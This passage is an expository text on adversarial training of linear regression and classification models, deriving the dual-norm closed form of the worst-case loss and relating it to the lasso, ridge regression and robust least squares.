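# Adversarial training of linear models as dual-norm regularization

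## Linear models, input perturbations and dual norms

Adversarial training fits a predictive model to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It minimizes the error after an imagined adversary has altered every training input in the most damaging way a fixed limit allows, whereas ordinary training uses the inputs unaltered. For a neural network, the worst alteration is usually too hard to compute exactly, so practitioners approximate it with a numerical search that they repeat throughout training. A linear model has a short formula for it. Substituting that formula into the training objective removes the adversary and leaves a penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty closely resembles those in the lasso and ridge regression, two standard statistical methods for keeping weights small, so we can learn something about robustness from results about these methods,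 and vice versa.

### Scores, residuals and margins

A linear model takes an input with $d$ features, a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and computes the score

$$w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d .$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ from $n$ samples, each with an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$. Many models also add a constant to the score. Changing the input doesn't change this constant, so we can ignore it when measuring how far the score moves.

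In linear regression, the target is a number and the score is the model's prediction of it. For example, statisticians often use a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, including age, body mass index and blood pressure. The target measures how far the disease has progressed. The residual $r = y - w \cdot x$ is the target minus the prediction, and least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weights that minimize the average squared residual.

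In binary linear classification, the target is a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of the score. The counterpart of the residual is the margin, $y\,(w \cdot x)$. It is positive when the classification is correct, and its absolute value is how far the score must move to flip the prediction. Classification losses decrease as the margin grows. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, is large for confident mistakes and approaches zero for confident correct answers.

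The residual and the margin both depend on the input $x$ only through the score $w \cdot x$. An adversary who can change $x$ but not $y$ can therefore affect them only by changing this score.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Suppose the adversary may add to each input a perturbation $\delta$ whose size, in some chosen norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $\ell$ for the loss, adversarial training solves

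$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Once the weights are fixed, the adversary picks the worst $\delta_i$ for each sample separately. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the problem reduces to ordinary training.

The formula keeps $y_i$ fixed, so it assumes that a perturbation within the budget does not change the correct answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a case where this is clearly reasonable. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes that small. For larger budgets, or for features like blood pressure, the assumption needs to be justified from knowledge of the data.

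### Three norms and what they permit

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector. Three of them do nearly all the work in this subject:

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_j |v_j|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j v_j^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_j |v_j| .$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute entries, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. An L-infinity budget lets the adversary move every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, which suits rounding error or sensor noise that affects all features. With an L1 budget, the adversary must divide a total of $\varepsilon$ among the features, so moving one feature by the full $\varepsilon$ leaves nothing for the rest. An L2 budget lies between the two. All three norms treat the features alike, which is appropriate only if the features are on comparable scales. A single budget of 0.1 makes little sense when one column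 holds ages in years and another holds concentrations in grams.

### The dual-norm bound

Every norm has a dual norm, and for weights $w$ it is

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v .$$

In words, it is the largest score that an input of size at most 1 can produce. A bound on the adversary follows almost at once. Perturbing the input shifts the score by

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) - w \cdot x = w \cdot \delta ,$$

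which does not involve $x$ at all. If $\delta$ is not zero, write it as $\|\delta\|\,u$, where $u$ has norm 1. Then

$$w \cdot \delta = \|\delta\| \,(w \cdot u) \le \|\delta\| \, \|w\|_* \le \varepsilon \|w\|_* .$$

The same argument applied to $-\delta$ bounds the downward shift, so $|w \cdot \delta| \le \varepsilon \|w\|_*$.

The adversary can also reach this bound. If $v$ attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm, the perturbation $\delta = \varepsilon v$ raises the score by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and $-\varepsilon v$ lowers it by the same amount. Scaling these perturbations down gives every shift in between, so the attainable shifts form the interval $[-\varepsilon\|w\|_*, \varepsilon\|w\|_*]$. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the L2 version of this interval to simplify its training problem.

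What remains is to find the maximizing vector for each norm.

**L-infinity budget.** The shift is the sum of the terms $w_j \delta_j$, each of which is at most $\varepsilon |w_j|$. Setting $\delta_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ brings every term to its limit, so the largest shift is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. El Ghaoui's *Hyper-Textbook* uses the same sign vector to show that the dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm.

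Under an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $w \cdot \delta$ is greatest when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the same direction as $w$. The worst perturbation is therefore $\delta = \varepsilon w / \|w\|_2$, and the shift is $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. The L2 norm is its own dual.

**L1 budget.** A unit of perturbation changes the output most when applied to the feature with the largest $|w_j|$, so the adversary puts all of $\varepsilon$ there, in the direction of that weight's sign. This raises the output by $\varepsilon \|w\|_\infty$. If several weights tie for the largest magnitude, any split of $\varepsilon$ among their features does equally well.

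These are instances of a general rule, stated in lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, that the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The same three directions appear in optimization, where *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) lists sign, gradient and single-coordinate steps as the steepest-descent steps for the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The mathematics is the same, with the gradient of the training loss in place of $w$.

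### A model with three weights

Take $w = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Norm that limits the perturbation | Worst upward perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | L1: 4.5 | 0.45 |
| L2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | L2: about 3.20 | 0.32 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | L-infinity: 3 | 0.30 |

Under the L-infinity budget, the three features contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The feature with the smallest weight still contributes because the adversary can move it as far as any other. Under L2 that feature contributes less than 0.01, and under L1 it contributes nothing.

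Now let this model classify an input correctly with a margin of 0.4. An L-infinity adversary with budget 0.1 can flip the prediction, since 0.45 exceeds 0.4, while the L2 and L1 adversaries cannot. More generally, the prediction is safe as long as $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ stays below the margin, so the budget at which it starts to fail is the margin divided by $\|w\|_*$. For this input that is about 0.089 in L-infinity, 0.125 in L2 and 0.133 in L1. The ratio is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, in the norm that limits the adversary. (Faghri and colleagues use the word "margin" for a distance of this sort rather than for the undivided product.)

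The same $\varepsilon$ allows larger perturbations in the L-infinity norm than in the L1 norm, so a larger shift in the score at equal $\varepsilon$ does not show that L-infinity adversaries are inherently stronger. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), for example, has an L1 size of 0.3, and an L1 adversary with a budget of 0.3 could shift the score by 0.9, twice as far as this perturbation does.

At equal $\varepsilon$, the gap grows with the number of features. If all $d$ weights have the same absolute value $m$, the largest shifts are $\varepsilon m d$ for L-infinity, $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$ for L2 and $\varepsilon m$ for L1. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so the L-infinity shift is 28 times the L2 shift and 784 times the L1 shift. Goodfellow and colleagues used this growth with dimension to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Many changes, each too small to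 notice, add up to a large change in the score. They demonstrated this with a logistic regression model, a linear classifier fitted with the logistic loss, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. After an L-infinity perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error was 99%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but they defended it on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people still read them easily. The experiment therefore shows that a linear model is vulnerable at this budget, but does not show the same for the tiny budgets of the 8-bit argument.

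Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If an independent coin flip decides whether each feature moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the average shift in the score is zero and the typical shift is about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An adversary who knows the signs of the weights can shift the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. In the 784-pixel case with equal weights, the ratio between the two is again 28. This is why the training objective uses a maximum over perturbations instead of an average over noise.

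### The lasso and ridge regression

Least squares can produce large, unstable weights when features are numerous or strongly correlated. The lasso and ridge regression each add a penalty to counter this:

$$\text{lasso:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1, \qquad \text{ridge:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_2^2 .$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the fit. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the lasso with a constraint instead of a penalty, minimizing the squared error subject to a cap on the L1 norm of the weights. He observed that this tends to make some weights exactly zero, which ridge regression usually does not do.

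Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1, and plain least squares gives the weights (3, −1, 0.5). With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression divides every weight by $1 + \lambda$ and returns (1.5, −0.5, 0.25). The lasso moves every weight towards zero by $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, stopping at zero, and returns (2.5, −0.5, 0). The lasso can remove small weights entirely because the slope of the absolute-value penalty stays constant as a weight approaches zero, whereas the slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero.

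Weights with few nonzero entries are called sparse, and weights spread over most entries are called dense. Ridge regression and the lasso also treat correlated features differently. If two features are identical copies of each other, ridge regression splits the weight equally between them, because the equal split has the smallest sum of squares. The L1 norm is the same for every split in which both weights have the same sign, so using one copy or both gives the same lasso objective.

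The square-root lasso, a close relative of the lasso, replaces the average squared residual with its square root and keeps the L1 penalty. A good $\lambda$ for the lasso depends on how noisy the targets are, which is rarely known in advance. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) explains that the square root removes this dependence.

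By the dual-norm bound, the largest change an L-infinity adversary can make to a linear model's output is proportional to $\|w\|_1$, which the lasso penalizes. For an L2 adversary, it is proportional to $\|w\|_2$, whose square ridge regression penalizes. The training problems are still not identical, because adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss of each sample, whereas the lasso and ridge regression add their penalty once, outside the loss.

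### From robust least squares to adversarial examples

Researchers studied this connection in the 1990s, before the term "adversarial training" existed, through robust regression, which is least squares against the worst perturbation of the whole data matrix within a given uncertainty set. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, reduced one such problem to minimizing the length of the residual vector plus a multiple of $\|w\|_2$. Independently, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, interpreted their solution as Tikhonov regularization, another name for ridge regression. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso, which penalizes the L1 norm, solves a robust regression problem in which the perturbation of each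 feature's column has its own bound. In their paper on adversarial examples, first posted in December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also obtained the L1 norm, but inside the logistic loss. Later work has connected robust regression with adversarial training. Most recently, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat the square-root lasso and adversarially trained regression as two ends of a single family.

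## Solving the worst case in closed form

The dual-norm bound reduces the adversary's search over $d$-dimensional perturbations to a search over one number, the score, which can take any value within $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ of $w \cdot x$. When the loss is convex, the worst score lies at one end of this range, so no search is needed.

### Only the two ends matter

Fix the target and write $L(z)$ for the loss at score $z$. In their 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show that if $L$ is convex, then

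$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(w \cdot (x + \delta)\big) = \max_{s \in \{-1, +1\}} L\big(w \cdot x + s\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The proof uses the dual-norm bound and the convexity of $L$. Between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so $L$ never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends of the range. The adversary can reach both ends, so this larger value is the maximum.

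Ribeiro and colleagues use tangent lines instead. A convex loss is the upper envelope of its tangents, so $L(z)$ is the largest value of $uz - L^*(u)$ over all slopes $u$, where $-L^*(u)$ is the intercept of the line with slope $u$. The adversary can raise the value on each line by at most $|u|\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which it achieves by pushing the score up if the slope is positive and down if it is negative. Taking the largest of these raised values over all the lines gives the loss at the shifted score. They note that the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional inputs.

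The closed form also covers models that apply a fixed matrix $S$ to the raw input before the weights. An adversary who perturbs the raw input can shift the score $w \cdot Sx$ by up to $\varepsilon\|S^\top w\|_*$. A common example is standardization, which divides each feature by its standard deviation $s_j$. An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ on the raw features then allows a shift of up to $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|/s_j$, so the same weight adds more to the shift when the feature varies less.

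### The closed forms for regression and classification

In regression, a perturbation changes the residual from $r$ to $r - w \cdot \delta$. The adversary does the most damage by pushing the prediction further from the target, which means down if it is already too low and up if it is too high. The absolute residual grows by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and for the squared loss

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y - w \cdot (x + \delta)\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

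Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, state this result for every Lp norm with $p$ from 1 to infinity. They point out that $\varepsilon$ is the same on both sides of the equation, so the penalty strength is also the size of a perturbation, in the units of the input. The lasso's $\lambda$ cannot be interpreted this way.

In classification, the loss $\ell$ falls as the margin grows, so the adversary lowers the margin as far as possible:

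$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y\, w \cdot (x + \delta)\big) = \ell\big(y\, w \cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the case of logistic loss with an L-infinity budget, but their published formula contains an error. It multiplies both the score and the penalty by the label, which is correct for $y = +1$ but makes the loss fall as $\varepsilon$ grows for $y = -1$. The label should multiply only the score.

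With the earlier weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the prediction can shift by up to 0.45. This shift can increase a residual of 0.2 to 0.65 in absolute value, which raises the squared loss by 0.38, from 0.04 to about 0.42. It can increase a residual of 2 to 2.45, which raises the squared loss by 2.00, from 4 to about 6. In classification, the same shift can reduce a margin of 0.4 to −0.05, which raises the logistic loss from 0.51 to 0.72.

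The regression formula holds for any loss that never falls as the absolute residual grows, and the classification formula holds for any loss that never rises as the margin grows. These conditions determine which end of the range is worse, so neither formula requires convexity. The classification formula therefore also applies to the error rate. Convexity matters in the next step, finding the weights.

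### Training without an adversary

Substituting the closed forms into the training objective leaves an ordinary minimization over $w$:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(|y_i - w \cdot x_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The regression problem is convex because $|y_i - w \cdot x_i|$ and $\|w\|_*$ are both convex in $w$, and squaring a non-negative convex function preserves convexity. Classification with a convex loss is also a convex problem, because the loss is convex in $w$ for any fixed perturbation and a maximum of convex functions is convex. In both problems, every local minimum is therefore a global minimum.

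In neural network training, the numerical search for a bad perturbation usually takes several gradient steps. On a linear model with an L-infinity budget, the first sign step already finds the worst perturbation, so further steps can't improve it. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They add that most refinements from deep learning don't help either, because they aim to improve the inner search.

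The 2022 and 2023 papers used CVXPY to solve the convex problem, but this general-purpose package is slow when there are many features. The 2024 paper used two dedicated solvers instead.

The solver for classification deals with the corners of the dual norm. The L1 norm has a corner wherever a weight is zero, and gradient methods converge slowly on functions with corners. The remedy is an extra variable $t$ that stands in for the penalty. Leaving out a scaling constant, the problem becomes

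$$\min_{w,\,t} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\, w \cdot x_i - t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \ge \varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

Because a larger $t$ only increases the loss, the solution can always take $t = \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The problem is therefore equivalent to the original, but the norm's non-smoothness is now in the constraint instead of the objective. Each iteration takes a gradient step on a smooth function and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an L-infinity budget, this second step shrinks all weights toward zero by the same amount and sets any that would cross zero to zero, much as the lasso does. After $k$ iterations the guaranteed error is of order $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with momentum, compared with $1/\sqrt{k}$ for plain gradient descent on sign-perturbed inputs.

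For regression, the solver rests on an identity for positive numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$(a + b)^2 = \min_{0 < \eta < 1} \; \frac{a^2}{\eta} + \frac{b^2}{1 - \eta}, \qquad \text{with the minimum at } \eta = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A version with more terms splits $(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$ into a weighted squared residual and weighted squares of the individual weights. With the $\eta$ values fixed, the problem is ridge regression with a separate importance for each sample and a separate penalty for each feature. The solver alternates between solving this ridge problem and recomputing the $\eta$ values. A weight near zero gets a very large penalty in the next round, so the method can drive weights to zero even though it uses squared penalties.

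Ribeiro and colleagues used the regression solver to predict a plant trait from genome data for 504 lines of wheat. It converged in less than five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. They also attacked the fitted models on seven regression datasets with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and adversarial training beat the lasso on all seven. The gap in $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the model explains, was large on an abalone dataset (0.18 against −0.37) and small on a diamond dataset (0.64 against 0.61). However, they had chosen the lasso's $\lambda$ by cross-validation on unperturbed data, so a heavier penalty might have closed some of the gap.

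*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the closed form to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a transformed input $\phi(x)$, possibly with infinitely many features. Perturbing $x$ no longer changes the score linearly, and the inner maximum is generally intractable, so the paper lets the adversary perturb $\phi(x)$ instead. The worst-case loss is then again $(|r| + \varepsilon\|f\|)^2$, where $\|f\|$ is the norm of the fitted function, and repeated kernel ridge regression minimizes it. This loss is an upper bound on the loss under any input perturbation that moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so a low value guarantees robustness to those perturbations. The bound can be loose because most perturbations of $\phi(x)$ correspond to no actual input.

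### A penalty inside the loss

Expanding the square in the regression objective shows how it differs from the lasso and ridge regression:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}_{\text{mean squared error}} + \; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_* \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i|}_{\text{mean absolute residual}} + \; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

The last term is a penalty on the weights alone. The middle term multiplies the norm by the mean absolute residual, so it penalizes the weights more heavily when the model fits worse. With $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 0.45$, the middle term is 1.8 if the mean absolute residual is 2, and 0.09 if it is 0.1. The lasso penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of norm in both cases.

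Rescaling the targets does not require changing $\varepsilon$. If we double every target and every weight, the residuals and the norm of the weights also double, so the whole objective is multiplied by four and the same $\varepsilon$ gives the corresponding solution. In the lasso, the squared error is multiplied by four but the penalty only by two, so $\lambda$ has to double too. This is closely related to why the budget $\varepsilon$, unlike the lasso's $\lambda$, can be set without knowing how noisy the targets are.

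The middle term also makes the objective depend on how the error is spread over the samples. For models with the same norm and mean squared error, the adversarial loss is lower when the error is concentrated on a few samples. Suppose two models with the same norm have residuals (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) on four samples. Both have a mean squared error of 1, so neither the lasso nor ridge regression distinguishes between them. With $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 0.45$, the adversarial loss is 2.10 for the first and 1.65 for the second.

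The loss determines how the penalty depends on the fit. Here $a = \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is the shift and $m$ is the margin. The last column gives the rate at which the average loss rises with $\|w\|_*$ when the unperturbed residuals or margins are held fixed.

| Loss | Without adversary | Worst case | Price per unit of $\|w\|_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $r^2$ | $(\lvert r\rvert + a)^2$ | $2\varepsilon$ × (mean absolute residual + $a$) |
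| Absolute | $\lvert r\rvert$ | $\lvert r\rvert + a$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | $\max(0, 1 - m + a)$ | $\varepsilon$ × share of samples with $m < 1 + a$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ | $\log(1 + e^{-m + a})$ | $\varepsilon$ × average probability given to the wrong label under attack |

With the absolute loss, the adversary adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to every sample's loss, whatever the residual. Averaging leaves this penalty unchanged, so adversarial training minimizes the mean absolute residual plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. No other loss in the table has a penalty that averaging leaves unchanged.

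The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero once the margin reaches 1. Under attack, a sample needs a margin of $1 + a$ to have zero loss, so only samples below that margin contribute to the norm penalty. If a tenth of the samples fall short, the norm's coefficient in the average loss is $0.1\varepsilon$.

The logistic loss has no such cut-off, so the effect of the shift shrinks gradually as the margin grows. A shift of 0.45 raises the loss by nearly 0.45 for a badly misclassified sample with margin −5, by about 0.21 at margin 0.4, and by less than 0.004 at margin 5.

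### The comparison with weight decay

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used this fading to distinguish adversarial training from L1 weight decay, their name for an L1 penalty added outside the loss. The penalty can nearly vanish inside the logistic loss once predictions are confident enough, but it never does when added outside, so they called weight decay the more "worst case" of the two. They also noted that the fading may never happen. If the model cannot fit the data well, its margins stay small, the penalty persists, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

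For a linear classifier, the penalty can fade so far that it no longer limits the size of the weights. Suppose some weights $w$ give every training sample a margin above $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so that no allowed perturbation flips any label. Multiplying these weights by a large number $k$ multiplies both the margins and the shift $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ by $k$. As $k$ increases, the attacked margins grow without limit and the logistic loss tends to zero, so no finite weights minimize it. Adding an L1 penalty of any positive strength stops this growth, because the L1 penalty also grows with $k$.

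They gave a second reason for the difference, which applies to classifiers with more than two classes. Such a model has one weight vector per class, and L1 decay penalizes each as if the adversary could attack every class score separately. But a single perturbation affects all the scores, and it can rarely align with every weight vector at once. The closed form in this section requires a single score, and in 2024 Ribeiro and colleagues listed a multiclass version of their solver as future work.

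Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout neural networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ worked well, but L1 decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, and kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its accuracy on new data. These results are weak evidence for the argument about fading, because the network is not linear and a coefficient outside the loss is not on the same scale as one inside it. The table shows the approximate conversion in the linear case. If the attacked model gives the wrong label an average probability of 1%, a budget of 0.25 gives the norm an effective coefficient of 0.0025.

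Four years later, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) defended weight decay. It describes adversarial training as translating the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling it. The closed form supports the description of adversarial training, since the adversary subtracts the same amount from every margin. Galloway and colleagues also reran the earlier test on handwritten 3s and 7s with the same budget. When they started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with L2 weight decay, the attacked error fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Training from a random start with a heavier penalty gave attacked errors of 43% for L1 decay and 64% for L2, again with about 4% error on clean images.

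The 99% is for a model with no defence, so these figures show that an ordinary norm penalty provides some robustness, but not whether adversarial training would provide more. Weight decay must have changed the direction of the weight vector, because shrinking the weights alone does not make a linear classifier more robust. Halving all the weights and the constant term halves both the margins and the shift, so every prediction is as easy to flip as before. Galloway and colleagues also warned against reading much into a single error rate under attack. An extreme L1 penalty reduced theirs to 25%, but they doubted that the model would be robust in any broader sense.

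### Gaussian data

The expanded squared loss contains the mean square and the mean absolute value of the residuals. For Gaussian data, one determines the other, so the objective can be analysed by hand. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) assumes that inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that targets are $y = w_0 \cdot x + \text{noise}$, where $w_0$ is the vector of true weights and the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. The paper considers the expected loss over this distribution, which the training average approaches as $n$ grows.

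For any weights $w$, the residual is $r = (w_0 - w) \cdot x + \text{noise}$. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so $r$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = (w - w_0)^\top \Sigma\, (w - w_0) + \tau^2 ,$$

which is also the expected squared error. The average absolute value of such a variable is $c\,\sigma$, with $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Putting both into the expansion gives

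$$\mathbb{E}\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = \sigma^2 + 2c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

Moayeri and colleagues show that the right-hand side is convex by writing it as $(1 - c^2)\,\sigma^2 + (c\,\sigma + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is convex because it is the Euclidean norm of a vector whose entries are affine in $w$. Both terms are therefore squares of non-negative convex functions with positive coefficients.

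The constant $c$ depends on the shape of the residual distribution. It would be about 0.71 for Laplace residuals, which have heavier tails, and 0.87 for uniform ones. The Gaussian assumption also keeps $c$ the same for every $w$, whereas with other inputs the shape of the residuals usually changes with the weights.

This formula depends on the data only through $\sigma$. The true weights $w_0$ minimize $\sigma$, so a small step away from them leaves $\sigma$ unchanged to first order, while a step that shrinks the norm lowers the penalty to first order. Any positive budget therefore moves the solution away from the true weights, unless $w_0$ is zero. Later sections use the formula to determine which input directions stay sensitive and when weight moves onto spurious features.

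The formula also ties adversarial training to the lasso and ridge regression more tightly than the training average does. Its value rises with both $\sigma$ and $\|w\|_*$, so the best weights must have the smallest squared error among all weights whose norm is no larger than theirs. Minimizing squared error under a cap on the L1 norm is the original form of the lasso, and minimizing it under a cap on the L2 norm is ridge regression. So for Gaussian data in the limit of many samples, every L-infinity budget gives the same weights as the lasso with some $\lambda$. Every L2 budget matches ridge regression with some $\lambda$, up to the point where the budget is large enough to make all weights zero, which ridge regression reaches only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. The argument fails on a finite sample because the mean absolute residual is no longer a fixed multiple of the root mean square,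 as the residuals (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) showed.

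## Which perturbation sets give the lasso, ridge and related methods

The L1 norm of the weights appears in both L-infinity adversarial training and the robust regression problem that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed is equivalent to the lasso. Both problems fit least squares under worst-case changes to the training inputs. The lasso problem limits the total change to each feature, which can be divided among the samples in any way. Adversarial training limits the change to each sample separately, so a smaller change to one sample doesn't allow a larger change to another. On a finite dataset, this difference determines whether the penalty separates from the loss.

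To compare the two, stack the training inputs as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, and the perturbations as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$ of the same shape. Row $i$ of $\Delta$ is the change to sample $i$, and column $j$ is the change to feature $j$ across all samples. The vector of residuals $r = y - Xw$ becomes $r - \Delta w$, and robust regression with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ solves

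$$\min_w \max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{U}} \|r - \Delta w\|_2 .$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the total squared error.

### A budget for each feature

Let $u_j$ be column $j$ of $\Delta$, and suppose its L2 norm may be at most $c_j$. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is that, for every $w$,

$$\max_{\|u_j\|_2 \le c_j} \|r - \Delta w\|_2 = \|r\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j| .$$

One half of the proof is the triangle inequality. Since $\Delta w = \sum_j w_j u_j$,

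$$\Big\|r - \sum_j w_j u_j\Big\|_2 \le \|r\|_2 + \sum_j |w_j| \, \|u_j\|_2 \le \|r\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j| .$$

The other half exhibits a perturbation that reaches this bound. Take $u_j = -c_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\, r/\|r\|_2$, so that every column points along the residual vector, with a sign that makes the errors larger. Each column has length $c_j$, as allowed, and the new residual vector is

$$r + \Big(\sum_j c_j |w_j|\Big) \frac{r}{\|r\|_2} ,$$

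whose length is exactly $\|r\|_2 + \sum_j c_j|w_j|$. If the residuals are all zero, any unit vector can take the place of $r/\|r\|_2$.

If every feature has the same bound $c$, the objective is $\|r\|_2 + c\|w\|_1$. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the square-root lasso with $\lambda = c/\sqrt{n}$. Ribeiro and colleagues restate the theorem with $\lambda = c$, which is inconsistent with their definition of the square-root lasso, where the residual norm includes the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. Unequal bounds give a weighted L1 penalty, with no penalty on features the adversary cannot perturb.

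Xu and colleagues take it as known that minimizing $\|r\|_2 + c\|w\|_1$ gives the same solutions as the lasso once $\lambda$ is re-tuned. Suppose $w$ minimizes this objective and leaves a residual norm $R > 0$. A small change in $w$ changes $\|r\|_2^2$ by about $2R$ times as much as it changes $\|r\|_2$. If we also multiply the penalty by $2R$, the changes in fit and penalty still balance. Because both problems are convex, the same $w$ therefore minimizes $\|r\|_2^2 + 2Rc\|w\|_1$. Dividing by $n$ gives the lasso with $\lambda = 2Rc/n$. The two methods thus reach the same solutions at different penalty values, but converting between these values requires $R$, which is unknown until the problem has been solved. The argument fails at $R = 0$, where $\|r\|_2$, unlike $\|r\|_2^2$, is not differentiable.

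In the earlier example with uncorrelated features of average square 1, plain least squares gave the weights (3, −1, 0.5), and the lasso with $\lambda = 1$ gave (2.5, −0.5, 0). Suppose the mean squared error of plain least squares is 0.25. The lasso moves each weight by 0.5, which raises the error by 0.75, to 1, so $R = \sqrt{n}$ and the matching column budget is $c = 0.5\sqrt{n}$. Each column of $X$ has length $\sqrt{n}$, so this lasso fit is the best response to an adversary who can change every feature column by up to half its length.

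That interpretation suggests a way to choose the penalty. Xu and colleagues propose setting $c_j$ so that the real noise in feature $j$ stays below it with a chosen probability. If the noise distribution is known, the value can be found by simulation. If only its mean and variance are known, they bound the probability with a generalized Markov inequality, which they compute by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization. As a rough guide, independent measurement errors with standard deviation $s$ give a column of noise with length about $s\sqrt{n}$, which corresponds to $\lambda = s$ in the square-root lasso. This choice is cautious because the theorem covers noise that lines up with the residuals in every column at once, which almost never happens with independent errors.

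### Budgets that tie the features together

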